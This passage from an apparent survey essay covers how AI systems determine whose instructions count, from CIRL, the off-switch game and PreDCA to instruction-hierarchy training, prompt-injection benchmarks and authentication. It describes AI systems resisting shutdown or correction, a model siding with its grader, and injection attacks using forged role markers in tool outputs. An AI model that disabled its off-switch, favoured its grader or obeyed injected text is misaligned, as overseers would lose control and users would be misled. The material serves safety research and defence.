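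In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition as a way to manage revision. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* describes an AI that would predict what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would do this for humanity as a whole and act on the wishes that converged. Designers could then leave some hard cases undecided, because these better-informed people might choose to extend their concern to uploads or animals.

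The AI would still have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate before it had any extrapolated wishes to consult. Including uploads could give a million copies of one person enormous influence over the result, while excluding uploads would deny them any say in that decision. According to the post, it is also doubtful that anyone can know whether the process would converge or whether it has only one end point. Yudkowsky apparently considered the proposal obsolete soon after he published it.

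### A category of evolved beings

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes a boundary based on how a being came to exist. It argues that human moral intuitions, such as fairness, evolved as ways to cooperate with other evolved beings, whose interests we can't simply rewrite. Because people construct AIs, they can try to give them goals that serve people, much as a beaver's dam serves the beaver. The post therefore calls it a category error to give an AI moral weight, and a dangerous one if the AI is powerful.

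By this standard, human uploads count because their minds are products of evolution, even though they run as software. Silicon creatures that had evolved in the real world would also count, because the material doesn't matter. According to the post, an AI should serve the wellbeing of all members of society equally, which now means every human and, to some extent, animals such as dogs and cats.

This boundary would exclude contented beings that a system built to raise its score. It wouldn't obviously exclude people whom the system had bred over many generations to be easy to please, since they would still be products of evolution, though directed evolution. A copied and heavily edited upload would also be a doubtful case, because its mind would be partly evolved and partly constructed. The post describes counting copies as a thorny problem.

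Many people will also object that origin is the wrong test. If a constructed mind could suffer exactly as a person does, its history would seem a poor reason to ignore its pain. The post replies that evolution responds only to how a being behaves and whether an alliance with it is useful, so whether it "really" suffers makes no difference. That may explain where moral intuitions came from, but it doesn't show that people should care only about what made those intuitions useful.

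A commenter raised a different problem, that evolved morality favours one's own tribe and that concern for everyone is a late and unusual development. If so, evolutionary psychology might support a narrower circle of moral concern than all of humanity. Earlier in the same exchange, the post's author had said that the definition covers only the intuitions that most people share. It may therefore not cover disputes about who belongs in the circle.

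*Constitutional AI Alignment* drafts principles for an AI that loves humanity, including "humans' descendants and whatever they might become". This wording protects people who change in unforeseen ways, but it could also cover people whom an AI had deliberately changed to suit its own goals, unless another principle forbade such changes.

A designer might reduce the conflict by keeping two lists, one of beings the system must not harm and one of beings whose satisfaction counts towards its score. An optimiser gains from adding contented beings to the second list but gains much less from lengthening the first. A being could therefore be added to the first list whenever there was serious doubt about whether it counted as human, but to the second only when people outside the system agreed. An upload would then be safe from the system but might get no help from it for years, and the system would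 have a reason to influence the people deciding whether to add beings to the second list.

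## Fixing whose instructions count

A system with a sound concept of a human must still identify which humans it answers to. Some theorists assume the system already has this information, and others define the principal by a causal link to the system. Companies that build language models mostly write down a ranking of principals and train their models to follow it.

### A human given by assumption

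*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game between a human and a robot, usually called CIRL. At each step both choose an action, and both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it watches her. Because the two share a reward, she gains by acting in ways that teach the robot, and it gains by learning from her.

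*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies a similar idea to a robot that a person can switch off. In an invented example, an action has a 0.8 probability of being worth 10 and a 0.2 probability of being worth −20, while being off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, its expected value is 8 − 4, or 4. If it waits for a person who knows whether the action would do harm and switches it off if so, its expected value is 8. The robot therefore has its own reason to leave the switch alone.

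The person doesn't have to be perfect. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth

8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e

which beats acting at once as long as e is below one third.

But the robot relies on its own estimate of e. If its designers overestimated human error and set e at 0.4, it would value waiting at only 3.2 and go ahead without her, even though waiting is worth 7.4 if she really errs 5 per cent of the time. A designer could also leave the harmful case off the robot's list of possibilities, and then the robot would expect to learn nothing by waiting.

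*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives scenarios in which errors in the reward function supplied by a programmer remove a system's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues for systems that shut down under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works, so that safety doesn't depend on getting every probability and reward right. He also finds problems with the simple ways of doing this.

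A correct model of the person may not be enough either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that a robot with another source of the same information might disable its switch and consult that source before deciding. The paper also cites a result that a robot acting on people's inferred preferences can serve them better than one following their literal orders when they aren't perfectly rational. Designers who want an obedient robot may therefore have to accept worse results, at least when its inferences are good.

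Those inferences also need a theory of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) point out that this relationship is much more complex than any of the standard models. They work out mathematically how far a person can depart from each model before the system draws faulty conclusions about her preferences.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) doesn't help a robot identify its human. The game has a fixed human player, H, and the robot is told from the start which actions are hers. If a burglar picks up the controls, the robot will treat his actions as evidence of what its owner wants. It can't allow for an impostor unless its designers add that possibility to the model.

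### A goal that could be mistaken

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted an AI to accept correction from its programmers without a separate rule ordering it to. An AI that is certain of its goals will resist correction, for the same reason as the realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues later studied. Yudkowsky therefore proposed that the AI treat its goals as guesses about something outside itself, an approach he called "external reference semantics".

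An AI could represent its aim of being friendly to people in three ways:

- "Achieve whatever my concept of friendliness contains." The AI can succeed by replacing the contents with something easier.
- "Achieve this description of friendliness." The AI can't cheat by editing its concept, but it will defend a faulty description against its programmers.
- "Achieve the thing that this description approximates." The AI gains nothing by editing the description, and it has a reason to listen to anyone who knows more about the real thing.

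Under the last wording, what the programmers type is evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI is 90 per cent sure that an action is friendly. It believes programmers approve 80 per cent of friendly actions and only 1 per cent of unfriendly ones. Their approval would raise its confidence to 99.86 per cent. Silence would instead raise it from 90 to 95.24 per cent, because programmers are more likely to comment when something is wrong.

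This calculation assumes that the programmers are at the keyboard. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an impostor is there instead and approves everything. The probability that an approved action is unfriendly then rises nearly sixfold, from about 0.14 to 0.81 per cent. An AI that overlooks this possibility will place too much trust in the approvals it receives.

Yudkowsky admits that the method is circular, since a young AI believes its programmers are reliable because they told it so. If it has any independent reason to doubt them, more assurances can't remove the doubt, because unreliable programmers would give the same assurances. Discovering that they had deliberately lied could discredit almost everything they had taught it. He also warns that a careless version would fail, leaving the AI to pursue whatever signals adjust its goals. In the experiments on o3, the model showed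 a related tendency, increasingly siding with the grader.

### Tracing authority back to its cause

Yudkowsky's "causal validity semantics" extends the idea from the AI's goals to its whole design. The AI regards itself as the product of its makers' intentions and tries to undo whatever interfered with them. He compares this to a typist who means to type "friendly", finds a stray "q" in the word, and deletes it, having no reason to think the new spelling is better. An AI could treat a programmer's slip, a bug, or a bit flipped by radiation in the same way.

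The makers could then correct even this part of the design. If they told the AI that giving it causal validity semantics was a mistake, it should ideally rewrite itself accordingly.

The underlying rule is that an effect can't be more valid than its cause. Yudkowsky calls it powerful but flawed, because it has no starting point. Nothing in the early universe was a valid source of purposes, so at some point an invalid cause must have had a valid effect. His answer is that anyone who uses the rule to eliminate everything also eliminates the rule.

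Knowing what caused an AI to exist also isn't enough to determine whose intentions matter. Its existence depends on its programmers, the people who funded them, everyone who chose not to interfere, and even the absence of a catastrophic asteroid strike. A thief who steals the AI and retrains it becomes one of its causes too. The original AI would presumably classify the thief's changes as interference, but after retraining, the altered AI makes that judgement. To distinguish its legitimate makers from people who tampered with it, the AI needs a concept of a legitimate maker that the tampering doesn't change.

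### PreDCA

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches mathematical theories of agents, later proposed a more formal version called PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance). The AI looks for the agents that could have prevented its existence, decides which of them are its users and pursues what those users want.

It relies on a framework called infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which a hypothesis covers both the physical world and the outputs of all possible programs. To test whether the world is running a certain program, the AI imagines that the program had given a different output and checks whether the world would look different. Some of the running programs are agents. The AI scores how well an agent G pursues a goal U with

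g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U as G does)

and subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest description of U. If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as G, then g is 10, and a goal that takes 4 bits to describe leaves a score of 6. Without the subtraction, a table would count as a superb agent whose goal was to be exactly that table.

**Detection.** An agent H is a precursor of the AI if H could have acted in a way that would have stopped the AI from existing. This definition can miss the AI's builder when a hypothesis already implies that H builds the AI, because imagining that H does otherwise contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests also checking slightly vaguer hypotheses that leave open whether H builds the AI.

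A critic raised a different objection, that the test could detect agents that don't exist because the outputs of different programs can be logically linked. For example, one program might search for a proof that a theory is consistent, and another for a proof that it is inconsistent. Only one can succeed, so changing the imagined output of either affects the world even if only the other is running. Kosoy replied that a real person involves many more computations than a single matching output, and the framework wouldn't find those for an agent that doesn't exist.

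The definition of a precursor includes far too many agents. Kosoy notes that it could cover any human who ever lived, and maybe some earlier hominids. It could also cover beings that run the AI in a simulation, if the AI believes such beings exist. Her first version therefore needed a classifier to separate humans from animals, other AIs and hostile simulators, but she had no concrete plan for building one. This brought back the problem the proposal was supposed to avoid, because the AI needed a description of a human before it could identify its principals.

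*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a research plan from 2023, replaces much of that description with a second causal test. The AI is first switched on in a room with its user, who can see everything it outputs while it observes much of what she does. At that moment, no other agent has as short and tight a loop of influence with the AI. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains no such user, or several. Critics asked whether a simulator could arrange a tighter loop for itself. Kosoy answered that the simulator would still have to reproduce the loop between the AI and its user, although a crude simulation of the user might not register as an agent.

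The loop picks out whoever is in the room. If the thief switches the AI on, he passes the test.

**Assistance.** The AI infers a goal from the user's program as it was before the AI could influence her. It gains nothing by changing her afterwards, so PreDCA addresses the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories more directly than any of the written instructions below. One reader objected that the scoring may favour the wrong goal. As a person takes more actions, a random policy becomes less likely to match them all, but the description of her brain stays the same length. With enough actions, the best-scoring goal might be to do exactly what her brain would do, including making its mistakes.

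Another problem was that the framework originally allowed an AI to place only positive value on running a computation, whereas people want some computations, such as those of a mind in pain, not to happen. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* calls this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports a "seemingly satisfactory" solution. The protocol itself was still informal in 2023 and is now called Computational Superimitation.

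Kosoy also points out that once the AI is confident it has found its user and her goal, it will defer to her only as far as that goal requires, so a mistake in identifying her could be very hard to correct. Fixing the user at the start also suits few real products, since the AI would stay tied to the original causal loop even if its principal resigned.

### Written rankings

Companies avoid much of this by stating who the principals are. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models names Anthropic, operators (who build products on the models), and users. Each normally gets more trust than the next, but the order isn't strict. Users keep some protections that operators can't remove, and an operator who gives clearly harmful instructions loses trust.

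The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a stricter "chain of command". Root rules from OpenAI come first, then system messages, developers' instructions, users' instructions and finally guidelines that the others can change. Both documents rank a business above its customers and below the company that trained the model. They differ mainly in how much they leave to the model's judgement.

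They treat text from tools similarly. If a user shares an email containing an order, Claude should treat the order as information, not as an instruction to follow. The Model Spec gives quoted text and tool outputs no authority by default, although someone higher up can grant them some, for instance by asking the model to follow the steps in a file. Under Anthropic's text, another AI agent can be a principal, because a party's position in the conversation matters more than what kind of entity it is. When Claude directs other agents, though, it should treat their replies only as information.

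Under Anthropic's text, Claude should also stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without permission. The same applies if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude shouldn't deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being retrained or shut down. The Model Spec focuses on instructions and actions that exceed the authority given. An instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one has no force, and an agent should stay within the scope its user agreed to.

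The rule for stolen weights might help against a thief who runs the model unchanged, provided the model detects the theft. It does much less against a thief who retrains the model first. Attackers could also exploit the rule by faking evidence of a theft, which might cause the model to stop working for its real principals. Requiring strong evidence reduces that risk but makes a real theft easier to miss.

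### Training a model to follow the ranking

A document affects a model's behaviour only through training or a prompt. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. They used invented conversations to train GPT-3.5 to follow lower-level instructions that were compatible with higher-level ones and ignore those that conflicted.

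Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's later training, which adds developers between the system and the user. They define the rule with sets of acceptable answers. B starts as the set of all possible answers. For each role in turn, from the highest down, C is the set of answers that its instructions allow, and

B becomes B ∩ C if at least one answer is in both, and otherwise stays the same.

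For example, the system message might forbid the model to reveal a PIN, while the user asks for the PIN in French. No answer satisfies both, so B stays the same. Read literally, the formula also discards the harmless request for French, because it treats the user's requests as a single set. In the accompanying explanation, the model ignores only the conflicting instructions, which would mean applying the formula to each instruction separately.

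Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on easy tasks, such as including a certain word, so that failures would come from mishandling conflicting instructions. A second language model wrote messages to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tested them against its current version and revised them. Short programs scored the responses. Some tasks penalised unnecessary refusals, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing whenever it saw a password.

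| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of robustness | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Attacks by people who adapted to the model | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer | 86% | 86% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1 | 71% | 66% |

The training helped most when an untrusted user's instructions conflicted with those of someone with more authority. It made no difference when the system message conflicted with the developer's instructions. The model's user preference score also fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI made these measurements itself. The human attackers still succeeded in about one of every eight attempts.

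Other groups have tried finer rankings. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) attaches a number to each instruction, so that a developer's configuration at level 82 overrides instructions at 61 and 40. Instructions within one message can then have different levels, which a fixed role label can't express. The software around the model has to assign the numbers, and since they appear as tags in the text, it also has to stop outsiders from typing their own.

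*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) generates training examples from pairs of text-processing instructions. It runs a program for each instruction to produce the answer the model should prefer and the one it should reject. This avoids using a human or model judge, whose mistakes the model could learn to exploit, but it limits the examples to tasks that a short program can do.

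### Marking instructions inside the network

Training on conflicts can leave a model relying on shortcuts such as position or style. Some researchers therefore change how the network represents text, so that instructions and data differ from the first layer onwards.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Ordinarily, the word "delete" has the same embedding in a user's request and on a web page. ASIDE, a 2025 method by Egor Zverev and colleagues, groups the numbers into pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a) if the token is part of the data. This rotates the embedding by 90 degrees and adds no parameters. The researchers reported that models trained this way separated instructions from data better and were harder to hijack, without special safety training.

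Segment embeddings do a similar job by adding a learned list of numbers for each level of authority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines them with new marker tokens in a five-level hierarchy.

An attacker can imitate the style of a system message, but nothing they type can change whether their words are rotated. These methods therefore suit the failure that Ye and colleagues found, in which style outweighed the role label. They still depend on the software to decide correctly which text is data. ASIDE also can't rank a developer above a user, because it only separates instructions from data and both of them give instructions.

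Even when a mark is clear, the model may not give it enough weight. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how a model can internally give a user's request too much weight relative to the system message that should override it, and explores possible remedies that work while the model is running.

### Test results from 2026

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios in *IH-Benchmark*, running each configuration five times. In some scenarios, a user asked for something the system message forbade. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a tool returned text containing an instruction. The researchers work at HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security.

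Overall scores ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 per cent. On average, the models followed the system message over the user 84.6 per cent of the time, but the user's request over the tool only 69.6 per cent of the time. Models that did well at one didn't always do well at the other. Several models resisted instructions to take unauthorised actions better than instructions to change the language or the facts in their answers. An injected sentence that can't make an agent send money might therefore still make it misreport a document.

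Warning the models about untrusted tool outputs helped some of them and not others. The strictest tests of system messages also required an exact form of refusal, so a model that kept the secret but declined in its own words still failed. Part of the gap between models may come from these details of prompting and scoring.

Even against the model with the best score, a determined attacker could still succeed. If each attack had a 2.2 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 89 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one version of a trick will often resist the next, so this figure overstates the risk from repetition, although an attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

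### Checking the sender outside the model

Authentication establishes who sent a message before the model reads it. A user logs in with a password or a physical key, or one program signs its messages with a secret code that another program can check. Software then gives the message the right role, so the model doesn't have to recognise anyone's writing. The software can also ignore text that merely claims to come from the developer.

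Authentication also handles changes in who the principal is better than the causal definitions do. When an employee resigns, her firm closes her account, and the assistant's software can stop treating her messages as instructions the same day.

A successful login shows only that somebody has the password. It doesn't distinguish a parent from a child who borrowed the account, or show what the account holder may ask for. Shapira and colleagues' agents needed to establish both who was writing and what that person was allowed to do.

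The model must then act on the label. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains why training a model to respect labels makes correct labelling more important. Once the software gives text a privileged label, a well-trained model gives that text more influence, whoever wrote it. Attackers have exploited this by putting forged role markers in tool outputs. A model that follows its ranking perfectly would obey every mislabelled command, including those a badly trained model might ignore by luck.

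For serious actions, designers can avoid relying on the model. A bank's software could refuse any transfer that the account's owner hasn't confirmed on her own phone, even if the agent treats the request as hers. This works for actions that pass through a checkpoint, such as payments, deletions and password changes. The method can't establish whether an agent's summary of an email serves the user or the person who sent the email.

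### How long hierarchy training lasts

Developers keep training a model after teaching it a ranking, and businesses may fine-tune it again for their own products. The results above compare different models, or one model before and after hierarchy training, so they don't measure how long the effect lasts.

*When Context Gets Root* gives a reason to expect the ranking of instruction sources to persist. Assistants in training data tend to obey system messages and users but not tool outputs, even when nobody designed the data to teach a ranking, so ordinary training may reinforce it. But the same pattern could teach a model to trust a label only because the text under it is usually reasonable. Such a model might do worst in the unusual conflicts that the ranking is meant to settle.

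Other evidence suggests that later training can do damage. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rank developers above users, it became worse at telling whether a developer or a user had lifted a restriction. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code changed its behaviour well beyond programming. Neither experiment tracked a ranking that had worked well beforehand, so they show that fine-tuning can have such side effects, but not how quickly it would weaken a ranking.

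A developer could check whether training has changed whose instructions a model follows by running the same conflict tests after every stage. Measuring the grader gap at each stage would show whether the model was coming to favour its grader over the people it should serve, which the conflict tests might miss. If the training tasks allow cheating, inoculation prompting might limit the wider effects of that cheating. A business that fine-tunes a model would need to repeat the tests on its own version, because the developer's published score was measured before that fine-tuning.
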